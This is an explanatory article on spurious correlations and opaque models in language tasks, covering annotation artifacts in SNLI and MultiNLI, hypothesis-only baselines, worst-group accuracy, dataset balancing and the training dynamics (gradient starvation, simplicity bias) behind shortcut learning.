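# Spurious correlations and lack of interpretability in neural language models

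## What are spurious correlations and black-box models?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the data but is not part of the task. A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose internal computation does not give them a reason they can understand. Neural networks for language tend to have both problems. Part of their high test scores comes from spurious correlations, and their inner workings are too opaque to show this directly. Much of the research uses the task of natural language inference (NLI).

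### An example from natural language inference

A natural language inference (NLI) system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must label the pair entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, and contradiction if it is definitely not true. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 550,000 such pairs. To build it, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", a worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show that workers often made a contradiction by negating something.

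A person labels the pair by comparing the sentences. Someone who sells sticks takes money for them, so the hypothesis cannot be true. But a system can reach the same label by answering "contradiction" whenever a pair contains a negation. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019) found in *Analyzing machine-learned representations* that 58.4% of the SNLI pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't" are contradictions and 20.0% are entailments, where chance would give 33.3% for each. The imbalance is larger in MultiNLI, a later dataset with more genres of text. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), 11,158 of its 14,671 training hypotheses with a negation word (76%) are contradictions.

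The rule seldom applies, though, because only 3.3% of SNLI's contradictions contain a negation. A simple classifier built by Gururangan and colleagues had to combine many such cues to label about two thirds of SNLI correctly without the premise. This can happen even if every pair is labeled correctly, because the fault lies in the mix of examples. The bamboo hypothesis, for instance, really does contradict its premise.

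### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

Nobody writes the negation rule into a model. If a model has it, it comes from training, and the standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its label and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function $\ell$ gives a large value when the model assigns a low probability to the right label. Training on $n$ labelled examples then looks for

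$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

the parameters with the smallest average loss. Nothing in the formula separates a right answer that depends on both sentences from a right answer that depends on "not" alone. If the two come with equal confidence, they lower the loss equally. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the same point about a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds: it receives images and labels, and no information about what defines either kind.

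Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pre-training fits a large network to unlabelled text by making it predict missing or following words. Fine-tuning then continues training on labelled examples of one task. To fine-tune BERT, a much-studied pre-trained model, researchers add a small layer that turns BERT's summary of the input into a score for each label. Most evidence on spurious correlations in language comes from fine-tuned models of this sort.

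Users of a large language model can often skip fine-tuning and instead describe the task in a prompt, which the model answers with a label. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains some. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't fit the model to the quirks of SNLI's labels. If the model's answers still link "not" with "contradiction", the link must come from earlier training or from the prompt. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested both kinds of prompt on NLI pairs in which negation matters. Larger models did hardly better than small ones, the largest often did worse, and worked examples noticeably helped only one mid-sized model on one dataset. Those models are long out of date, and misunderstanding a negation is a different fault from using it as a shortcut to the label.

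### Correlation, shortcut and harm

Write $a$ for an attribute of the input, such as "contains a negation word". The attribute has a spurious correlation with the label $y$ in a dataset when

$$P(y \mid a) \neq P(y) \quad \text{although } a \text{ is not part of the task.}$$

In SNLI, $P(\text{contradiction})$ is 0.333 and $P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{negation})$ is 0.584. Counting examples is enough to check this inequality, but deciding whether $a$ is part of the task requires a judgement about what the task is for. For example, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, both in photographs and in the world. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the background is spurious if the model should recognise a bird by its body, but relevant if the model should sort birds by habitat.

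Negation is a hard case for judging which correlations are spurious. The word "not" matters to NLI because adding it to a hypothesis can turn an entailment into a contradiction, but its presence alone, whatever the premise says, should not be used to predict the label. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) extended this idea to all words in *Competency Problems*. They argued that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry information about the label, so $P(y \mid x_i)$ should be uniform for every word $x_i$, and any departure from that is spurious. On this view, even "amazing" is a spurious cue to a favourable film review, because the word can also appear under negation or in sarcasm.

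Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tested the proposal on a toy grammar and found that a feature can correlate with the label even when changing the feature would not change the label. Long hypotheses in SNLI tend to be neutral, for instance, but padding a sentence with empty words does not make it neutral. A label can also depend on a feature with which it shows no correlation, as it would on "not" in a dataset that used the word equally often under all three labels. Almost every feature correlates with the label to some degree, so Eisenstein concluded that identifying the correlations that threaten a model's reliability requires domain knowledge. This seems right for practical purposes. The stricter rule describes an ideal test of linguistic competence, but it flags far too many correlations to be useful for predicting where a given model will fail.

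The field uses the term loosely, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) pointed out. Some definitions also limit how strong the correlation can be. In *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its trainer's body language, Ye, Jiang and colleagues require that the spurious attribute also occur with other labels. Steinmann and colleagues object that a cue that accompanies its label in every training example can be just as spurious, and the formula above allows for this.

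People also use "spurious correlation" for what a model does and for the harm that results, but these need separate names. The correlation itself is a property of a dataset, whether or not a model uses it. A shortcut is a decision rule, based on a spurious correlation, that a trained model actually uses. Harm occurs when someone applies the model where the correlation fails. A model can follow a shortcut for years without causing harm if its inputs continue to resemble the training data, and Gardner and colleagues grant that a system built only to sort film reviews does well to exploit the word "amazing".

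Dasgupta and colleagues traced the effect of the negation cue on InferSent, an NLI model from 2017. They trained it on SNLI, where it reached 84.84% accuracy on the test set, and then tested it on pairs that can't be solved by spotting particular words. For example, "The woman is more cheerful than the man" entails "The man is not more cheerful than the woman" and contradicts "The woman is not more cheerful than the man", though the two hypotheses contain the same words. InferSent tended to predict "contradiction" for both and got 45.24% of such pairs right, which is worse than guessing at random between the two labels.

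### Average and worst-group accuracy

InferSent's two scores come from different kinds of test. An in-distribution test comes from the same source as the training data, usually through a random split of one dataset, so it contains the same spurious correlations. In an out-of-distribution test, those correlations differ. A model that relies on a shortcut can do very well on an in-distribution test, and its average score will not reveal the problem. The invented figures below show how this happens with 1,000 test pairs, with entailment and neutral merged into one row.

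| | Negation word in the hypothesis | No negation word |
|---|---|---|
| **Contradiction** | 196 of 200 correct (98%) | 270 of 300 correct (90%) |
| **Not a contradiction** | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | 456 of 480 correct (95%) |

The model gets 928 pairs right, an average accuracy of 92.8%. It fails on 14 of the 20 negated hypotheses that are not contradictions, but this group is so small that a perfect score on it would raise the average by only 1.4 points. When the training data has the same proportions, getting this group right likewise does little to improve the training objective. On a new test with equal numbers of all four groups, the same model would average about 78%.

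Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, with groups defined by label and spurious feature. Here it is 30%, however the proportions change. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured it for BERT on MultiNLI, using six groups defined by label and whether the example had a negation word. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT averaged 82.5% on the test set and 65.7% on its worst group. Its worst-group accuracy on the training examples was 99.9%, so it had fitted the rare cases almost perfectly but still did badly on new ones. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word.

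The 17-point gap is consistent with a negation shortcut but does not prove one, because neutral pairs with a negation may be harder for other reasons. The measure also requires someone to name the feature beforehand. Sagawa and colleagues could form their groups because Gururangan and colleagues had already reported the negation words. If nobody has thought of a cue, the failures it causes are not measured separately and are hidden in the average. If people could identify a model's reasons from its computation, they would not have to guess the cue first.

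### What "interpretable" means

Anyone can download and inspect BERT's roughly 100 million parameters, but they do not show why the model predicted "contradiction". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) sorted the meanings that researchers give to "interpretable" into two categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation.

Transparency means that a person can understand how the model works. In the strictest version, simulatability, a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability is a weaker requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. For example, one node of a decision tree might represent patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, and one example is a proof that the procedure will reach a unique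 solution. A model's type doesn't guarantee any of these properties, and Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model without changing it. The explanation may be a sentence justifying the output, a picture of what the network has learned, a map of the input parts that most affect the output, or a list of training examples that the network represents similarly to the input. This approach suits networks too large for a person to step through, and it does not reduce accuracy. Lipton warned that such explanations can be plausible but misleading.

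Transparency does not remove a spurious correlation either. Lipton (2017) observed in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that linear models, like neural networks, fail to tell essential correlations from spurious ones. If a linear NLI model puts a large weight on "not", someone may notice the shortcut, but the model still relies on it. Lipton's earlier paper describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The records showed fewer deaths among these patients because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

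Lipton's main complaint in 2017 was that papers "claim interpretability, often axiomatically, without defining it". Sometimes their only evidence was an attractive visualisation. He considered whether researchers shared a definition that no one had written down, but the variety of usage persuaded him that they did not. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and uses his kinds of transparency. This vagueness matters for spurious correlations because an explanation that reassures a doctor may not reveal that a model is reacting to the word "not".

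In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) call the lack of interpretability and the reliance on spurious correlations two of the most critical limitations of deep learning models for language. They argue that interpretation methods had already exposed such correlations, but mainly for people to inspect, and that few researchers had explored whether the same interpretations could make a model unlearn them automatically.

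## How do misleading cues get into language datasets?

Many misleading cues in language datasets come from the people who wrote the examples. Workers who have to invent hundreds of sentences settle on a few easy ways to write them, so recognisable words recur. Natural language inference (NLI) is the best-studied case, but such cues also occur in existing text, such as the forum posts in the 20 Newsgroups corpus, and in the preference ratings that companies use to train chat models.

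### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how SNLI was built. About 2,500 people contributed through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The instructions presented each hypothesis as an alternative caption for a photo that the workers did not see. In the example they were given, the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The true alternative was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

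With little thought, a worker can produce an entailment by replacing a specific word with a general one, a neutral hypothesis by adding a detail that the caption doesn't mention, and a contradiction by negating something or describing a different activity. Gururangan and colleagues found traces of all these habits in SNLI. The words "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are especially common in entailed hypotheses, which also often replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses contain many modifiers, such as "tall" and "sad", and many clauses that give a cause or purpose. Typical signs of a contradiction are negation words, "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. The worked example may have primed the workers, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick".

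The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the caption that served as the premise. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

Using photo captions made contradictions especially easy to write. Bowman and colleagues chose captions to solve a problem with earlier datasets, in which it could be unclear whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same event. With a caption, workers could assume that both sentences described one scene. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI* states that people therefore treat the premise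 in caption data as a full description of the scene, so anything important that it leaves out counts as absent.

This produces pairs such as "A boy in a large pool" and "Nobody is in a pool", which are labeled a contradiction. In the data that the same 2025 paper examines, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" has that label.

Bowman and colleagues told workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions, and had about a tenth of the pairs relabelled by four more workers each. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs. But relabelling checks pairs one at a time, so it can't detect an imbalance across the dataset.

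*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which used the same procedure with different premises. The premises were sentences from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction, and 387 workers wrote the hypotheses. The paper already reported that 48% of the development pairs with a negation were contradictions, and suggested that the baseline models might be tracking this pattern. The 48% figure seems to include negations in the premise, which would explain why it is well below the 76% for negated hypotheses.

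According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation correlates with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. A model that learns this correlation has therefore learned a pattern that comes from the crowdsourced writing task.

### Hypothesis-only classifiers

A hypothesis-only classifier is an NLI model that is given the hypothesis but not the premise. The label describes a relation between the two sentences, so such a classifier should do no better than the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If it does better, the hypotheses contain information about the labels.

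Gururangan and colleagues correctly labelled two thirds of SNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Always choosing the most common label, the majority baseline, would be correct for only 34.3% of SNLI. On MultiNLI, fastText reached 53.9% accuracy for genres in the training data and 52.3% for new genres, against majority baselines of about 35%.

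Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a version of InferSent that reads only the hypothesis. In some of the datasets, workers wrote the hypotheses. In others, a program produced the pairs and people only judged them. For the rest, researchers converted data from another language task.

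| Dataset | Source of the pairs | Approximate size | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set, familiar genres) | Written by workers | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
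| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six datasets, with the largest relative gains where workers had written the hypotheses. The four datasets without a gain are also the four smallest, so the classifier may have had too few examples to learn from. These results therefore don't show that the other methods introduce fewer misleading cues.

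The classifier's gains also have different causes in different datasets. To make FN+, researchers replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues sampled hypotheses that the classifier had labelled correctly and found that 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others. In SPR, many hypotheses make claims that anyone can judge from general knowledge, such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". The classifier beat the best published result on SPR (80.6%), but part of that success comes from facts about the world rather than from flaws in how the hypotheses were written.

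A dataset can contain misleading cues even if a classifier given only the hypotheses scores low. In SNLI, for example, a hypothesis that only repeats words from the premise is a cue for entailment, but a classifier needs both sentences to detect the repetition.

### The habits of individual workers

Some cues are specific to one writer. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They knew who had written each example in all three datasets. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote about a quarter of them. When the researchers added the writer's identifier to the input, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be due to chance.

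BERT was then tested on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size, for all five groups of writers tried. On MultiNLI, accuracy ranged from 4.6 points lower to 2.5 points higher.

A drop like this might only mean that the new writers asked harder questions. For each of the most productive writers in turn, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30% of that writer's test examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. If the questions were just harder, a few examples in the same style should help little. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question sets but hardly changed on MultiNLI, so MultiNLI's writers seem to differ mostly in how hard their examples are. Many of its labels can still be predicted from the hypothesis alone, which suggests that the workers shared the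 writing habits that make this possible.

Geva and colleagues recommend that test examples come from different writers than the training examples. This shows whether a model has learned one person's style, but it can't show whether the model has learned a habit that nearly everyone has, or one that all the writers picked up from the instructions.

### Is every predictive word an artefact?

Gardner and colleagues, who regard every link between a single word and a label as spurious, also offer a model of how the links arise. Take a task with two labels and a word that goes equally often with each in an unbiased pool of examples. A writer draws examples from the pool, but when the word comes with label 0, the writer rejects the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Every example that pairs the word with label 1 survives, and a share $1-r$ of those with label 0 do, so

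$$P(y=1 \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This probability is 0.5 without bias, 0.67 when $r = 0.5$, and 1 when the writer rejects every such example. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result looks similar to what people produce, not that people write this way. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so more data from the same process will make the imbalance easier to detect but will not bring the probability back to 0.5.

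To detect it, they use a standard test for proportions:

$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $p$ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias. $z$ is the distance between $p$ and $p_0$ in standard errors. SNLI has three balanced labels, so $p_0 = 1/3$. If 45% of a word's occurrences are in examples labeled as contradictions, $z$ is about 2.3 when the word occurs 90 times and about 7.4 when it occurs 900 times.

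Whether 2.3 is large enough depends on how many words the researchers test. SNLI has about 28,000, so at a significance level of 1%, chance alone would flag about 280. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 1% by 28,000. This raises the cut-off to about $z = 5$, which only the word with 900 occurrences passes.

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of $P(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) / P(\text{label})$. In a dataset with balanced labels, this ranking depends only on $P(\text{label} \mid \text{word})$, apart from adjustments for rare words. The $z$ statistic also accounts for word frequency, so it picks out common words with a mild imbalance. The words "for" and "to" have the highest $z$ values for the neutral label, which would fit the habit of adding a purpose.

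Models seem to pick up these milder imbalances. Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave the label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 points higher for the high-$z$ words. As they acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural, so this is weak evidence about whole sentences.

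A small imbalance can also produce a high $z$ if the word is frequent. A word that has a given label 35% of the time, barely above one third, reaches $z = 5$ if it occurs 20,000 times.

Eisenstein objects that such imbalances would arise even if nobody wrote in a biased way. His toy grammar produces short opinions about food. A positive opinion combines either a plain verb with a positive adjective ("was great") or a negated verb with a negative one ("wasn't disappointing"), and a negative opinion does the reverse. For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the label on its own, half of all positive opinions would have to be phrased like "wasn't disappointing" and half of all negative ones like "wasn't great", but hardly anyone writes that way.

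If reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, even though swapping one food for the other would not change the opinion expressed. Eisenstein recommends focusing on such words because another population of reviewers could easily have the opposite preference.

Negation does not fit this description, because adding "not" often does change the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are the more common kind in language tasks. A model needs to learn how they combine with the rest of the text, not ignore them. The $z$ statistic does not distinguish "not" from "pizza", so it is more useful for listing possible artefacts than for confirming them.

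### Can balancing remove the cues?

Researchers could try to correct an imbalance in a dataset by adding, deleting or editing examples, but deletion can create new misleading cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with that word will be entailments and neutral pairs, so the word will become a cue for those labels instead.

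Editing existing examples can also introduce misleading cues. Gardner and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, words in edited examples stop predicting the label if the edits change the label about half the time. If every edit changes the label, words that the editor leaves alone end up with the opposite label, which reverses the imbalance. They checked this on two hand-edited datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the median rate of label changes per word was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited questions had a detectable imbalance. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited texts had imbalances much like those of the originals.

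Schwartz and Stanovsky make a more basic objection in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. They imagine a training set of four film reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the word pairs as well would mean adding "very good" with a negative label, and so on for the other three, which would leave nothing to learn. Balancing every combination of words in real data, up to the length of the longest text, would have the same result. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing could remove the misleading patterns and keep the useful ones.

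They also doubt that a balanced dataset is desirable. When a text leaves something out, readers rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A dataset with equal numbers of happy and unhappy recipients would not teach a model this default. They suggest giving models more context, letting them abstain when the context is insufficient, and replacing large-scale fine-tuning with prompting.

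Gardner and colleagues argue that a dataset cannot be perfectly balanced, but they acknowledge that partial balancing can still help. They looked at SNLI examples that earlier researchers had classed as ambiguous based on a model's behaviour during training. This subset had far fewer word imbalances than a random sample of the same size, and the earlier researchers had found that models trained on such examples generalised better.

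Another option is to stop asking workers to write examples. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) tried two methods that generated pairs automatically, so workers only had to label them. They gave each method the same amount of workers' time. Models trained on the resulting data did no better on other NLI datasets or other tasks than models trained on worker-written hypotheses.

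### Hypotheses written by language models

Replacing crowdworkers with large language models can make the problem worse. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT classifiers on the hypotheses alone, without the captions. Accuracy was 72% on the human hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

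The GPT-4 result comes from repetition, not poor labelling. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of its total, and Mistral similarly overused "sitting on a bench". When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of those on the human pairs.

The models' hypotheses also shared some patterns with the workers'. A classifier trained only on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on human ones. Many of the words that gave away a label came from the instructions, such as "There" in GPT-4's entailments, "catch" in Llama's neutral hypotheses and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions. The worked example about the two dogs thus seems to have influenced the models much as it influenced people. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) suggests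 this happens because language models tend to copy features from examples in a prompt. It reports the same accuracies for the human and GPT-4 data, so it does not independently confirm them.

All three models date from 2023, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The prompt also matters. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) reports that Hosseini and colleagues used a language model to generate both premises and hypotheses across many subject areas, and found that training on this data improved performance in new areas. That is a good reason to vary the prompts, but it does not show that the hypotheses were free of cues.

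### Adversarial collection

A different approach is to reward workers for writing examples that a model doesn't already classify correctly. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used it to build the ANLI dataset. Each worker received a passage and a label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. After each attempt, the worker saw the probabilities that the model assigned to the labels, and could try again up to a limit of five or ten attempts. When the model misclassified a hypothesis, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

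Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, training a new model after each. In the first round, workers tried to fool BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the later rounds, they faced a group of models based on RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT. The program picked one at random each time so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The premises were passages of several sentences, at first from Wikipedia and in the last round also from news, fiction and other sources. Some workers wrote only for the test set, as Geva and colleagues had recommended.

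ANLI's test sets contain only pairs that the model misclassified, which removes cues from them. If BERT can identify a contradiction from the word "not", the worker writing the pair has to try something else. Nie and colleagues report that classifiers given only the hypothesis do poorly on these test sets. Models given both sentences also struggled. RoBERTa, trained on all the available data, scored 92.6% on SNLI but 44.4% on the third round of ANLI.

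The training set lacks this protection because it includes hypotheses that did not fool the model. Over the three rounds, the model disagreed with the worker's label on only 18.5% of the hypotheses, and the rest could easily contain the usual stock phrases.

Even in the test set, selection works only against cues that the opposing model has learned, so a habit that the workers share can remain if the model has not picked it up. Selecting examples that the model gets wrong could also create reversed cues, just as deleting contradictions that contain "no" does. If BERT takes "not" as a sign of contradiction, the negated hypotheses that fool it will mostly be entailments or neutral pairs.

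## Why does training favour the cues?

Ordinary training makes a model likely to learn to use misleading cues. Spotting a negation word is much easier than comparing two sentences, and it quickly lowers the average loss. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes two possible sources of the problem: the statistics of the training data and the model's inductive bias, which is its preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

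The statistics of the training data can be enough to make a model rely on a cue. If the cue carries information the model can't get elsewhere, using it improves predictions on data from the same source. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss. It is harder to explain why a model relies on a cue when the core feature, the property the task is meant to test, predicts every label correctly.

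### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with labels $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. The core feature $c$ always equals $y$. The cue $z$ equals $y$ in 900 examples and $-y$ in the other 100, the exceptions. Logistic regression gives the correct label of an example the probability

$$p = \sigma\big(y(wz + vc)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

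where $w$ is the weight on the cue and $v$ the weight on the core feature. Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, the slope of the loss. For $v$, the size of the total gradient is the sum of $1-p$ over all examples, so an example contributes less as the model becomes more confident of its label. The sum for $w$ is the same, except that the exceptions count negatively.

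Both weights start at zero, so every $p$ is 0.5. The gradient is 500 for the core feature and $450 - 50 = 400$ for the cue. If the two features were equally easy to compute, the model would therefore learn the core feature slightly faster. But suppose that the model can read the cue at once and needs longer to compute the core feature. Training then adjusts $w$ first, until the 900 agreeing examples and the 100 exceptions balance. This happens at $p = 0.9$ for the agreeing examples and $p = 0.1$ for the exceptions, where the log-odds are $w = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.33, and the gradient left to teach the core feature is

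$$900 \times 0.1 + 100 \times 0.9 = 180.$$

The cue has removed 64% of the original gradient, although it contains no information that the core feature lacks. A more reliable cue removes more, so if it agreed with the label 990 times, the remaining gradient would be only 19.8.

A gradient of 180 is still enough for this simple model to learn the core feature eventually. The shortcut could last if training stopped too early, or if the model found another way to fit the 100 exceptions, such as memorising them. In that second case, the exceptions would no longer hold the cue's weight at 2.2, and as that weight grew, the gradient from the other 900 examples would shrink as well.

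### Gradient starvation

The slowdown in this example is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the network and $r_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

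$$\frac{d r_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the same examples. The proof assumes a task with two labels and an extremely wide network, whose output is roughly a linear function of its parameters.

In one experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. After ordinary training, the network was right on 23.7% of the test images. When they added a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling, accuracy rose to 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%.

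The penalised network still learned colour. On coloured images without a digit, both networks scored 9.4%, about what a model would score by following colour alone. But the penalised network had also learned the shapes of the digits and was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh colour when the two disagreed. Pezeshki and colleagues compare relying on an easy cue to reading a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A reader who learns to follow the arrows has no reason to learn chess, even though the book contains the information needed to learn it.

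This experiment is less clear-cut than the worked example. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, and colour was the better predictor on the training data. The researchers also used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty, and they say the results should be read only as a probe of what the method can do.

Later work on images suggests that a network may forget the core feature as well as fail to learn it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) measured the encoding of the cue and the forgetting of the core feature separately in vision models. Earlier layers mostly contributed to the encoding and later layers were responsible for the forgetting, but neither effect was confined to a single layer. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models the cue and the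 core feature as competing strategies whose shares change during training. In this model, random variation in the data can keep the cue dominant.

### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation begins when a network learns one feature before the others. According to Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, this is the simplest feature, and the network may never use any other. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels. A feature is simple if a single cut-off separates positive from negative examples, and more complex if the two alternate in several bands along a line.

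Researchers trained networks on artificial data with one simple feature and many banded ones. Every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values between examples, which destroyed its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

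The result was similar for pictures that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. Networks trained on these pictures used only the digit, although GoogLeNet, one of these networks, classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When Shah and colleagues removed it, networks of the same size learned the complex features and scored 100%. The networks that relied on the simple feature had fitted 98.4% to 99.9% of their training examples, more than that feature could predict, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions.

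Shah and colleagues conjecture that real spurious features tend to be simple too, but they tested only artificial data and images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier studies relied on such data because there was no general definition of a feature. They offer a definition for small networks.

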